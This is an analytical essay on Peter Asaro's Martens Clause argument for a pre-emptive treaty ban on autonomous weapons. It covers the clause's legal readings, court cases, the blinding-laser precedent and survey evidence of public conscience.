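# Peter Asaro's "Jus nascendi, robotic weapons and the Martens Clause" and the case for banning autonomous weapons

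## The chapter and the clause it relies on

"Jus nascendi, robotic weapons and the Martens Clause" is a 2016 book chapter by the philosopher Peter Asaro. Asaro argues that states should prohibit autonomous weapons through new international law before the weapons come into general use. He bases his argument on the Martens Clause, an 1899 treaty provision that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no treaty rule applies. He uses *jus nascendi*, Latin for law "of being born", to mean law that is still being formed.

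Asaro is a professor of media studies, according to The New School's *Peter Asaro* profile, and he trained in computer science and the history and philosophy of science. In 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental association that presses for limits on military robots. He was its vice-chair when he addressed United Nations talks in August 2019, according to ICRAC's news page *Peter Asaro*, and ICRAC now lists him as chair. He is therefore a leading advocate of a ban as well as a scholar of the subject.

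Asaro (2012) had made a related case in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, arguing that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, implicitly requires human judgement. He found this requirement in principles such as distinction (attackers must tell fighters from civilians) and proportionality (the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain). He also argued that the human rights to life and due process create a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force. The 2016 chapter reaches a similar conclusion through the Martens Clause.

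The chapter closes *Robot Law*, a collection edited by Ryan Calo, A. Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and published by Edward Elgar. It covers topics from liability for injuries caused by home robots to automated policing, and ends with two chapters on war. Kerr and Katie Szilagyi wrote the other war chapter. As Sousa e Silva (2016) noted in a review of the book, they think states urgently need an international agreement on military robots but take no firm position on what it should contain. Asaro takes up that question and says what the agreement should do.

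### What the ban would cover

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The armed drones that have operated over Afghanistan, Yemen, Pakistan and Iraq fall outside this definition because, as the Oxford Martin School's *Robo-Wars* notes of remotely piloted aircraft, a human operator directly controls the release of the weapon. The usual example of an autonomous weapon is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea has stationed along its border with North Korea. It meets the definition only if it can fire on what its sensors detect without anyone approving the shot. If a soldier has to approve each shot, it is a remote-controlled weapon.

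Advocates of a ban usually phrase their demand as a requirement for meaningful human control, meaning that a human must exercise real judgement over each use of force. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases such as a person who presses a button every time a screen flashes, who is in some sense in control. But states have never agreed on a definition, and how much time, information and freedom to refuse the person needs remains open. *Heed the Call* (2018), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, treats a ban and a requirement for human control as equivalent, since requiring human control prohibits any weapon without it.

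The same report held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Some lawyers had already argued that, on any plain definition, armies had been fielding them for some time with little complaint. The disagreement matters for Asaro because a ban is pre-emptive only if states adopt it before anyone fields the weapon.

### The text and its origin

The clause is named after Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a jurist and diplomat who represented Russia at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates were trying to write down the rules of land war but could not agree about occupied populations. Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, describes a quarrel over civilians who took up arms against an occupying force. The large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom an army could execute, but smaller states wanted them to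 count as lawful combatants. According to Human Rights Watch, this was part of a wider dispute about how much authority an occupier should have. The great powers wanted a treaty that defined this authority, while the lesser powers objected to turning an earlier political declaration into law because they thought it protected civilians too little.

Martens offered a declaration that did not change the status of resistance fighters. Under it, people not covered by the written rules could still claim whatever protection custom, humanity and conscience gave them. This broke the deadlock. The Belgian delegate, who had objected to some of the draft provisions, voted for them after the conference adopted the declaration. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, a Russian article in the International Review of the Red Cross, describes the declaration as a "spontaneous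 compromise".

The 1899 version of the Martens Clause appears in the preamble to the second Hague Convention and applies "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued". In cases the convention's regulations do not cover, inhabitants and warring parties remain under the "protection and empire" of the principles of international law. These principles result from the "usages established between civilized nations", the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience".

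The version now in common use comes from Additional Protocol I of 1977, which extended the protections of the Geneva Conventions. In cases that neither the Protocol nor another agreement covers, civilians and fighters remain under the "protection and authority" of the principles of international law. The three sources of those principles are now "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Most of the changes only modernise the wording, but the Protocol also drops the opening words about a more complete code, so the clause no longer reads as a temporary measure until a fuller treaty is written.

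Between those dates, the clause appeared in different places in later treaties. The drafters of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 put it in the articles on denunciation, the procedure by which a state leaves a treaty, so that a state that left would still be bound by custom and the clause's other principles. In 1977 negotiators moved it from the draft preamble of Additional Protocol I to Article 1, among the general principles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of this body of law, wrote in its commentary that the clause is useful because no code is ever complete, and it prevents the assumption that a treaty allows whatever it does not forbid. The ICRC also called the clause a "dynamic factor" that keeps the principles applicable however technology changes. Additional Protocol II, on civil wars, has a shorter version in its preamble that mentions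 humanity and conscience but not custom.

Weapons treaties also include versions of the clause. Human Rights Watch lists the preambles of the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The clause is also in the preamble to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. A preamble does not create binding rules by itself, but lawyers use it to interpret the treaty's articles.

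### Three readings of its legal force

None of these treaties explains what the clause does. Ticehurst wrote in 1997 that it had no accepted interpretation, and that has hardly changed. The ICRC left it out of its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law because it considered the clause insufficiently developed. Paulina Rob of the University of Cologne, writing in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* after a workshop in September 2025, still found lawyers divided along much the same lines.

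**A reminder that custom still applies.** On the narrowest reading, the clause merely confirms that customary international law still binds states after they sign a treaty on the same subject. Customary law is unwritten law, formed by the general practice of states together with their belief that the law requires the practice (*opinio juris*). Rob distinguishes some variants of this reading. In one, a rule that negotiators left out of a treaty may still be custom. In another, the clause is a warning against the *Lotus* principle, named after a 1927 case about a collision at sea, by which states may do whatever international law does not forbid. That variant is already close to the wider readings, since it removes the presumption of freedom, though it doesn't specify what should replace it.

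Suppose a sentry gun fires without human approval and no treaty names it. On the reminder reading, its users must still obey the general rules, so using it among farmers would be unlawful if it could not tell a farmer from a soldier. If the gun could meet those rules, an opponent would have to find a customary ban on weapons of its kind, which is hard for a new weapon because there is so little state practice to cite. There may also be a political obstacle. In the nuclear weapons case of 1996, the United States argued that custom could not form over the objection of the states whose interests it most affected. Ticehurst inferred that this would let states possessing a weapon stop the rest of the world from outlawing it.

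Other lawyers read the clause as an independent source of law. Because it lists custom, humanity and public conscience separately, they argue that humanity and public conscience must be something other than custom. Human Rights Watch makes this argument against the reminder reading, citing the ordinary rule that each term of a treaty should have some meaning. On this view, humanity and conscience are legal standards in their own right, and a weapon that offends either is unlawful in itself.

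On this reading, the sentry gun could be illegal today without any treaty or custom against it, even if it never hit a civilian and even for a state that had objected throughout. Its illegality would depend on showing that a machine's decision to kill offends humanity or conscience. Critics see this as the reading's weakness. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood, whom Ticehurst quotes, called public conscience "too vague a concept" to support a separate rule of law, and added that the idea had attracted little support.

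The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position. He held that humanity and conscience do not create rules but give "fundamental guidance" on how to interpret existing ones. Where a rule is in doubt, he thought lawyers should read it in a way that is "consonant with general standards of humanity and the demands of public conscience".

On Cassese's reading, the clause would matter where existing law is unclear, but it would not outlaw the sentry gun by itself. For example, the standard in proportionality law is what a reasonable military commander would have done, and nobody wrote it with a machine in mind. A lawyer following Cassese could argue that the doubt should be resolved by requiring a human to judge proportionality. On that argument, the gun would be unlawful in some uses, perhaps most, under a rule that states had already accepted. If the rule were clear and the gun complied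 with it, the clause would not make the gun unlawful.

Rob also places in this middle ground the idea that the clause relaxes the test for custom itself, giving more weight to what states believe the law to be and less to what they have done. This could make a large difference for a weapon hardly anyone has used, because states could in principle create a customary ban by declaring, widely and firmly enough, that they regard the weapon as unlawful.

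### What the courts have done with it

Two judicial statements come up in nearly every discussion of the clause. The older one is from the Krupp trial, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried the industrialist Alfried Krupp and eleven others between November 1947 and June 1948 on charges that included plundering occupied countries and using forced labour. The judges said that the clause turned custom, humanity and public conscience into "the legal yardstick" for situations that the specific provisions "do not cover". The plunder convictions did not depend on the clause, although this wording makes it sound like more than a reminder. In the extracts in the ICRC's *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, the tribunal calls the relevant articles of the Hague Regulations "clear and unequivocal" and finds violations of Articles 43 and 46, on respect for local law and for private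 property. The tribunal sentenced Krupp to twelve years, according to the law report *United States v Krupp*.

The case closest to Asaro's problem is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The United Nations General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. States disagreed about how the Martens Clause applied. Russia argued that it was redundant because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied the complete code that the delegates of 1899 were waiting for. Nauru replied that modern treaties still included the clause. The United Kingdom accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make nuclear weapons lawful, but argued that the clause did not make them unlawful either. It held that opponents had to identify a prohibition in customary law.

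The Court rejected the Russian view, holding that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted" and that it had been "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". The Court also treated the clause as part of customary law. It did not say how the clause worked, and Ticehurst complained that the remark about technology gave little guidance.

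Two of the dissenting judges went further. Judge Koroma called the search for a specific ban on each weapon "an extreme form of positivism". Positivism is the view that only rules to which states have consented are law. Judge Shahabuddeen set out the fullest judicial case for treating the clause as an independent source of law. He asked what rule of conduct the clause laid down if it only reminded states of rules that existed elsewhere. He also argued from the Belgian vote of 1899 that Belgium's delegate must have thought the declaration gave real protection, since he accepted it in place of the protection he had failed to get from the disputed articles.

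The majority looked for a prohibition in the usual sources, treaties and custom. In the extracts in the ICRC casebook, the Court observes that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, and that they had so far prohibited weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties. It found no such treaty for the use of nuclear weapons in general. It found no customary ban either, because states were "profoundly divided" on whether fifty years without nuclear use reflected a legal belief or just the absence of an occasion. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but the judges could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake.

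The General Assembly had passed resolutions against nuclear weapons year after year by large majorities, and the Court gave them some weight. It saw in them a "nascent *opinio juris*", an emerging legal belief that the practice of nuclear deterrence was keeping from becoming law. When Asaro took up the idea of emerging law, autonomous weapons had no such entrenched practice behind them.

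## How Asaro argues from the clause to a ban

Lawyers usually distinguish *lex lata*, the law as it stands, from *lex ferenda*, the law as someone would like it to be. *Jus nascendi* falls between the two. It is a norm that states and others have begun to accept but that does not yet bind anyone. Asaro thinks the law on autonomous weapons has reached this stage, and writes that a norm of meaningful human control over targeting is already emerging.

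In the case of the South Korean sentry gun, a lawyer asking about *lex lata* would look for a treaty or custom that forbids the gun to fire without approval, and might find none. An advocate of *lex ferenda* needs only good reasons for a prohibition. Someone who says that a prohibition is forming has to point to governments and others who are coming to accept it. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) quotes Asaro as saying that the best place to look for emerging norms is the public forums where states and individuals try to articulate their conscience. Law in formation can also stay unfinished. In 1996 the International Court of Justice saw a nascent legal belief against nuclear weapons, but the states that possess them still do not accept a ban.

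### The argument in four steps

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. General rules such as distinction and proportionality apply to them, but the people who wrote those rules did not have in mind a machine that chooses its own targets.
2. Where specific law is missing, the Martens Clause invites moral reflection on what new law should say.
3. That reflection, guided by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, condemns killing without meaningful human control.
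4. States should therefore prohibit autonomous weapons by treaty before the weapons come into general use.

The word "invites" is Asaro's own. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, he says that the clause invites "moral reflection on the role of the principles of humanity" and of public conscience in establishing new humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch makes the stronger claim that the clause legally requires a moral assessment wherever specific law is lacking, and repeats it in its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). On either reading, the clause at most obliges states to consider the moral question, not to answer it with a ban, so steps 3 and 4 need separate support.

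Campaigners had used the clause in this way before the chapter appeared. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a memorandum to diplomats, gave concerns under the clause as one of four reasons for a new binding instrument. Asaro adds the claim that a treaty would complete a process already under way.

Step 3 depends on what the principles of humanity require. Asaro suggests that they stem from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to *Of Killer Robots and Dictates of Public Conscience* (2020), by de Carvalho, a law student. De Carvalho infers that, because the Declaration puts human dignity at its centre, a weapon that violates dignity would also violate the principles of humanity. Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon would violate dignity because a machine cannot understand the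 value of a life or the significance of its loss, and because it reduces the person it targets to an object.

As it stands, this argument is too broad. An artillery crew that shells a map reference at night does not consider its victims as individuals either, yet the law of war permits this if the target is military and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. An advocate of a ban can reply that somebody at least decided on the bombardment, knowing that people might die. The objection to autonomous weapons then depends on who makes the decision, a view Asaro had already defended at length in 2012.

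### The duty not to delegate killing

Asaro's 2012 article argues from human rights and humanitarian law, without the Martens Clause. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make lethal decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether a machine should make them at all. A ban that depended on the empirical question would lose its justification once engineers built a machine that met that standard, so he tries to answer the moral one.

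Asaro starts from how people apply the law of war. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and ICRC guidance sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or to injure protected people, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. A farmer who shoots at soldiers unlawfully attacking his family may meet the tests of harm and causation, but he fails the test of purpose, because defending others against unlawful violence is not taking part in the war. To recognize this, an attacker has to understand what is happening and why the farmer fired. Asaro concludes that soldiers have a legal duty to deliberate about the lives their actions may take, rather than a calculation to carry out, and that only a human can fulfil this duty.

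Asaro also argues that a commander may pass on the authority to use force only to another person who can be held responsible for its use, and must then supervise that person. Because a machine cannot be held responsible, nobody can legitimately give it that authority. The United States Air Force divides an attack into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro counts a system as an autonomous weapon if it carries out the "target" or "engage" stage without direct human control. He also requires the person in control to be properly trained and accountable for the decision.

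The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the most ambitious opposing proposal, an "ethical governor", which is software that would stop a weapon from carrying out any attack that humanitarian law prohibits. Arkin also argued that robots might avoid many human mistakes, partly because they can sacrifice themselves where nobody would expect a soldier to. Asaro replies that a machine this good at telling civilians from fighters should advise the soldier, who would still decide. This is persuasive where there is time to take advice, but less so where seconds count or where a tired operator would overrule a correct machine. In those cases human review could lead to more deaths. Asaro insists on it even for a process "measurably better than human performance".

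Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had written that a principle of this kind is hard to argue about because people simply accept it or do not. Asaro answered that the principle is already implicit in humanitarian law, which assumes human agents throughout. But the drafters of the Geneva Conventions assumed human agents because all soldiers were human, not because they had decided to exclude machines. The article therefore makes a good case that existing rules fit machines badly, but a weaker one that they already forbid machines to decide.

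### The ban on blinding lasers

States have already banned one weapon in advance, partly on grounds like these. In October 1995 they adopted Protocol IV to the CCW, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Human Rights Watch treats the protocol as the main precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the protocol's history follows Asaro's four steps fairly closely.

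No treaty dealt specifically with blinding lasers (step 1). A general rule prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but lawyers could argue about whether it covered blinding soldiers, since armies may lawfully kill them. At a 1991 ICRC meeting of experts, the organization's lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck said that states could restrict a weapon on policy grounds and should take particular account of the criteria in the Martens Clause (step 2). Like Asaro, she was using the clause as a guide to what the law should become.

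Moral condemnation followed (step 3). Several speakers at the ICRC's meetings called weapons designed to blind "socially unacceptable", and the United Nations Development Programme later described them as "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity". The ICRC ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. At the conference that adopted the protocol, Chile hoped for preventive action against inhumane technologies, so that nobody would have to remedy the misery afterwards (step 4). The protocol came into force in July 1998.

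This history shows that people used the clause's language, but it is weaker evidence that the language influenced governments. Of the sources Human Rights Watch cites, a European Parliament resolution comes closest to the clause's wording, calling deliberate blinding contrary to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". The Parliament passed the resolution in December 1995 to urge states to ratify the protocol, which they had adopted two months earlier.

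The comparison holds in some important respects. In both cases, campaigners asked states to act under the same convention against a weapon that armies had not yet used widely. General rules already applied to both weapons, and the dispute was about whether to add a specific one.

The comparison with blinding lasers fails because autonomous weapons are a broader category. A blinding laser is one kind of device that causes a characteristic injury. Autonomous weapons could include aircraft, submarines and gun turrets, and a person shot by a sentry gun has the same wound whether or not a soldier approved the shot. Asaro acknowledged in 2012 that a ban would be new in arms control because it would regulate how someone decides to use a weapon, whereas earlier treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects. He thought negotiators could define the class and then argue over borderline cases,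 such as missile defences and systems that a human supervises. Human Rights Watch concedes that the category is broad and replies that the weapons' greater impact makes a ban more urgent, but urgency does not make the category easier to define.

The comparison with blinding lasers also fails on military value. An army that gives up blinding lasers can still shoot enemy soldiers, and the protocol allows it to use lasers for finding ranges and guiding bombs. It could lose far more by giving up autonomous weapons. Asaro lists their attractions as less risk to personnel, lower costs and fewer people needed, and Human Rights Watch notes that proponents also value their speed. A state that expects these advantages has a much stronger reason to refuse a ban, and under the CCW's consensus rule one refusal can block a treaty. So although the laser ban is good evidence that moral objections can support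 a ban in advance, it is poor evidence that states will accept one on a weapon they badly want.

### Whether existing law already covers the weapons

The Martens Clause applies in cases "not covered" by treaty, so some lawyers conclude that it does not apply to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cites two American specialists in the law of war, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, for the view that humanitarian law covers these weapons adequately. They also point to the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) added that customary law already prohibits a weapon that cannot meet the legal standards, whether or not states adopt a ban.

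Human Rights Watch answers that none of these treaties has a specific rule on autonomous weapons, and that the Krupp judgment's wording makes the clause apply wherever specific rules are missing. This reading seems better, because distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon. If general rules like these were enough to exclude the clause, it would hardly ever apply to a weapon.

Schmitt's point about customary law is correct, but it applies only to weapons that fail the legal tests. General law might well permit a sentry gun that distinguished soldiers from farmers more reliably than any human sentry, and Asaro would still object because no person would decide to fire. A ban would be redundant only if every autonomous weapon failed the tests, and Schmitt's argument does not depend on that.

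In his 2012 article, Asaro finds a requirement of human judgement in existing law. Sousa e Silva, in his review of *Robot Law*, similarly reports that Asaro thinks humanitarian law opposes all use of robots in war unless they are under meaningful human control. This reading makes it harder for Asaro to argue that the law leaves a gap. His best answer is that the requirement is implicit and other lawyers dispute it, so a treaty would settle the matter by stating it. In 2012 he also gave practical reasons for a clear rule. It would set a limit before a series of small steps towards automation made one hard to find, and it would direct research money towards systems that help people make better decisions.

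Some lawyers say that armies already use autonomous weapons. If so, the claim that a prohibition is already emerging would have to overcome contrary practice, which a similar claim about nuclear weapons has failed to do. Asaro wrote in 2012 that autonomous weapons were not in use, but that states could still ban them "going forward" if they were. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions support him on the second point, since states adopted both after the weapons had been used for decades. He admits that those treaties may not have eliminated the weapons, but says the treaties made them harder to produce at a profit and to use without repercussions.

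### A reason to make law

The United States addressed the clause in April 2015, in a statement to the talks in Geneva, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015). It called the clause "germane to the issue of autonomy" but denied that the clause is a rule prohibiting any particular weapon. It said the claim that the clause makes autonomous weapons illegal as a category was "not supported". It wanted states to review each weapon in light of its context and intended use.

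This is a strong objection to the claim that the clause already bans autonomous weapons. An advocate who reads the clause as an independent source of law might still make that claim, but the majority in the nuclear weapons case looked for a prohibition in treaties and custom. De Carvalho doubts that an argument from public conscience would succeed before the same court and expects the clause to matter more in politics.

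Asaro can accept the American objection and keep all four of his steps, because he needs the clause only as a reason to make law, not as a prohibition already in force. He therefore does not have to show that a court would enforce the clause, or which of the three readings is right. The dispute about coverage also matters much less, because states may write a treaty whether or not existing law has a gap. Asaro was still arguing this way in May 2025, when, speaking for ICRAC (2025), he told a United Nations meeting that ethics had provided "a valuable basis for international law in the past".

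Recent legal writing has not changed the balance of opinion much. *Reviving the Martens Clause* (Cachide, 2025), a master's thesis in law at Porto, suggests that the clause may not be a prohibition by itself but can provide a normative foundation for one, which is close to Asaro's position.

If the clause only supplies a reason to make new law, however, a critic can ask what it adds to Asaro's moral argument of 2012, which he made without it. It adds a little. States have agreed in treaty after treaty that humanity and public conscience matter in war, so a government cannot easily dismiss an appeal to them as irrelevant to weapons law. The American statement conceded this relevance with the word "germane". But the clause doesn't establish how a government should weigh these considerations against military advantage, or whether a ban is the right response.

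Anderson and Waxman, for example, agreed that new norms were needed but opposed a treaty. They considered a prohibition unworkable and ethically questionable because autonomous weapons would develop inevitably and in small steps, and some would spare civilians by being more precise. They wanted the United States to shape expectations about the weapons before others did. Asaro replied that people still choose whether to adopt a technology once it becomes possible. He also thought that a series of acceptable steps could lead to an unacceptable result, and he saw this as a reason to set a limit early.

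Human Rights Watch argues against regulation, saying that confining the weapons to certain locations would neither stop them from spreading to users with little regard for human life nor protect the dignity of the people they killed. The first objection partly applies to a ban too, since such users might ignore it, but a ban on production would leave fewer weapons for them to acquire. The second objection rules out regulation only for someone who already accepts that a machine's decision to kill violates dignity wherever it happens. The United States considered the Martens Clause and concluded that careful national reviews were enough. To refute this conclusion, Asaro has to rely on the duty he defended in 2012 or on evidence that the public conscience has already rejected these weapons.

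## What counts as public conscience, and what surveys show

Anyone collecting evidence of public conscience must first decide what it is. The third step of Asaro's argument is that public conscience condemns killing without meaningful human control. A government that disagrees can reasonably ask whose conscience he means and how he knows what it requires. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, another founding member of ICRAC, noted in a blog post for the ICRC (2017) that many people consider this difficulty a decisive objection to treating the clause as a source of law. Asaro uses the clause only as a reason to make law, but he faces the same difficulty because his argument still depends on public conscience favouring a ban.

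### Duty and opinion

Asaro says that conscience implies "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty" (quoted in Human Rights Watch 2018). By this definition, an objection to autonomous weapons is a matter of conscience if it rests on the belief that a person must make every decision to kill, but only an opinion if it rests on their cost. Asaro would look for conscientious objections in public debate, scholarship, art, private reflection and collective action. He is wary of polls because the wording of a question can sway the answers, and because people may answer without considering right and wrong.

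The jurist Theodor Meron, whose 2000 article on the Martens Clause is the usual starting point for lawyers, looks for public conscience in the opinions of the public and of governments. In his account, public opinion can push governments to recognize a norm that few of them yet follow. His example is the Rome conference that set up the International Criminal Court, where delegates made it a war crime to recruit children as soldiers because public feeling was so strong, although little state practice supported such a rule. Meron had already used the phrase *jus nascendi* for norms that develop this way.

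Meron knew that the public can support cruelty. Many Serbs under Slobodan Milošević at least tacitly supported harsh measures against the Kosovars, and antisemitism was popular in Europe before the Second World War. He thought consulting both governments and the public gives some protection, since each may correct the other. Consulting both would not have helped much in Serbia, where the government and much of the public agreed.

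Meron's approach accepts polls and official statements as evidence of conscience. Asaro would accept them only if they express a sense of duty, but he would also count an engineer's refusal to work on a weapon, which neither would record. If most people and most governments want to ban a sentry gun because its sensors often mistake farmers for soldiers, Meron could treat this as public conscience, since the view is widely shared and is moving governments towards a new rule. Asaro could not, because these people object to the gun's mistakes rather than to a machine deciding to shoot, so better sensors would satisfy them.

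### The opinion polls

Polls from 2013 to 2018 consistently found majorities against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reported all of those below except the 2018 Ipsos poll.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | The "trend toward using" completely autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | Over 1,000 people from 54 countries | Developing and using the weapons | 56% opposed |
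| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | Using the weapons | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2018 | People in 26 countries | Using the weapons | 61% opposed |
| Belgian national poll, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | Whether Belgium should support efforts to ban the weapons | 60% agreed, 23% disagreed |

The political scientist Charli Carpenter designed the 2013 survey, in which 39% of respondents strongly opposed autonomous weapons and 53% supported a campaign for a ban. Carpenter (2013) pointed out in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* that people with military connections objected more than the general public did. Of active-duty personnel, 73% were opposed. This is probably the least reliable number in the survey, though campaigners often cite it because soldiers know war at first hand. Active-duty troops make up well under 1% of American adults, so unless YouGov deliberately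 recruited more of them, the 73% is based on very few people.

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a group that studies the ethics of robotics, also asked for reasons, which makes its poll the most useful for Asaro. Of all respondents, 34% (about three-fifths of those opposed) rejected the weapons because they thought humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Others cited unreliability, the spread of the weapons or the lack of anyone to hold accountable. On Asaro's definition, the 34% is better evidence of conscience than the 56% who were opposed overall, but it is a minority of respondents. The sample is also small, averaging about twenty people per country.

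The 2017 Ipsos poll is much larger, but its average hides wide differences between countries. In Russia 69% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, as did 67% in Peru, while 60% in India and 47% in China were in favour. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, so anyone making a claim about the conscience of humanity cannot treat them as exceptions. Ipsos also told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which may have led some of them to think there was something to worry about.

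The polls are now eight to thirteen years old. In 2017, Sparrow described the weapons as still mostly hypothetical and doubted that enough people knew about them for a poll to carry much moral weight. He also said that no reliable method exists for finding out what most of the world thinks about anything. According to Kowalczewska and Kijewska (2022), in *War Algorithms in Modern Deliberative Democracies*, the Stop Killer Robots campaign commissioned the Ipsos surveys, with another in 2020. The campaign's sponsorship is a reason to read the questions closely, though it doesn't make the answers false.

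### How firm the opposition is

More recent research has used survey experiments, which give groups different information and compare their answers. The political scientist Michael Horowitz began this work with *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Without any added context, 48% of his American respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and the rest were unsure. Support rose significantly in groups told that the weapons would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms disappeared once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the weapons.

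Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience. Carpenter disagreed in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that his scenarios all favoured the weapons and invited people to set their moral concerns aside. He had not asked anyone to imagine a robot killing civilians or turning on its owners. Even so, she noted, 50% remained opposed after hearing that the weapons were necessary and effective. This is no lower than the 48% opposed without any context, so either most of the shift in opinion came from undecided people or the two figures come from different questions.

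Carpenter's own survey had asked people to explain their views in their own words. Most supporters of autonomous weapons wanted to protect their own country's forces, and few mentioned civilians. Opponents tended to give moral reasons, and some feared disaster. She concluded that opinion might be split but that conscience clearly favoured caution. This method suits Asaro's definition better than a simple count for and against, though someone can favour caution without believing that a machine must never decide to kill.

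Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had told some respondents that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons, and had left out scenarios in which they performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed to begin with. He also doubted that open questions could settle the matter, because people often cannot put their moral attitudes into words and someone who objects to an autonomous weapon may object to weapons in general. Horowitz is right that attitudes formed with so little information may not survive a real political argument, but as Carpenter correctly argues, Horowitz's results do not show that the moral objection is absent.

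Carpenter's best evidence for her view comes from research on torture. When pollsters described a ticking bomb and said that torture would work, some Americans changed their minds, yet a majority still opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency. People can believe they have a duty and still be tempted to break it when they are afraid. The public conscience may therefore condemn autonomous weapons even if support for them rises when the nation's own troops are in danger.

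The effect of error rates is harder to explain this way. In *Algorithmic Aversion*, a 2023 study, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested three possible sources of opposition, namely the risk of accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible and the indignity of automated killing. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"*, people who were at first averse to the weapons soon leaned towards them when the machine in the scenario had a lower risk of hitting the wrong target. Mentioning command responsibility or dignity had little effect.

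This is awkward for Asaro because fewer errors are not a temptation to do wrong. Someone who believes that only a human may decide to kill should, like Asaro, object even to an accurate machine. Many of these respondents, like the people in the sentry gun example, seem to have objected to mistakes. An advocate of a ban might answer that a reminder about dignity changed little because people who care about dignity had already considered it. That may be true of some, but it does not explain why others came to favour the weapons once the error rate fell.

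The same researchers, with Anja Dahlmann, have since run an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* explains that earlier experiments surveyed almost only Americans and often made terrorists the target, which may have raised approval. The earlier results therefore describe American opinion better than the global opinion to which the clause appeals.

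### Whose deliberation counts

If support for the weapons depends this much on context, polls are weak evidence that the public recognizes a moral duty. Sparrow proposes to look instead to "the public conscience", the conclusion of an open and inclusive debate, which he distinguishes from the "conscience of the public", a sum of individual opinions. People in such a debate have to give reasons that others could accept, which draws them away from narrow self-interest. He would trust the result more if the participants were more varied.

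Asaro's list of places to look for conscience fits this idea, and Human Rights Watch similarly gives weight to experts because they have often thought about the question at length. But experts object for different reasons. By June 2018, more than 3,500 scientists had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban. The letter warned mainly of an arms race, which is a serious argument but one about consequences. A pledge that AI researchers published in July 2018 said that nobody should ever leave it to a machine to decide whether a person dies. Of the two, only the pledge plainly expresses a duty of the kind Asaro means. Open letters also record only the people who sign them, so they cannot show how many experts considered the matter and disagreed.

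Choosing which experts and organizations to consult can also introduce bias. Sparrow warns that specialists in the ethics of new weapons tend to come from the powerful countries developing them and often have close ties to the military. Kowalczewska and Kijewska favour "qualified public opinion", meaning the views of civil society groups, experts and scientists who take part in democratic deliberation, and they suggest that Stop Killer Robots could be the "epitome of public opinion". But that organization was founded to obtain a ban, so its views are not neutral evidence that the public wants one.

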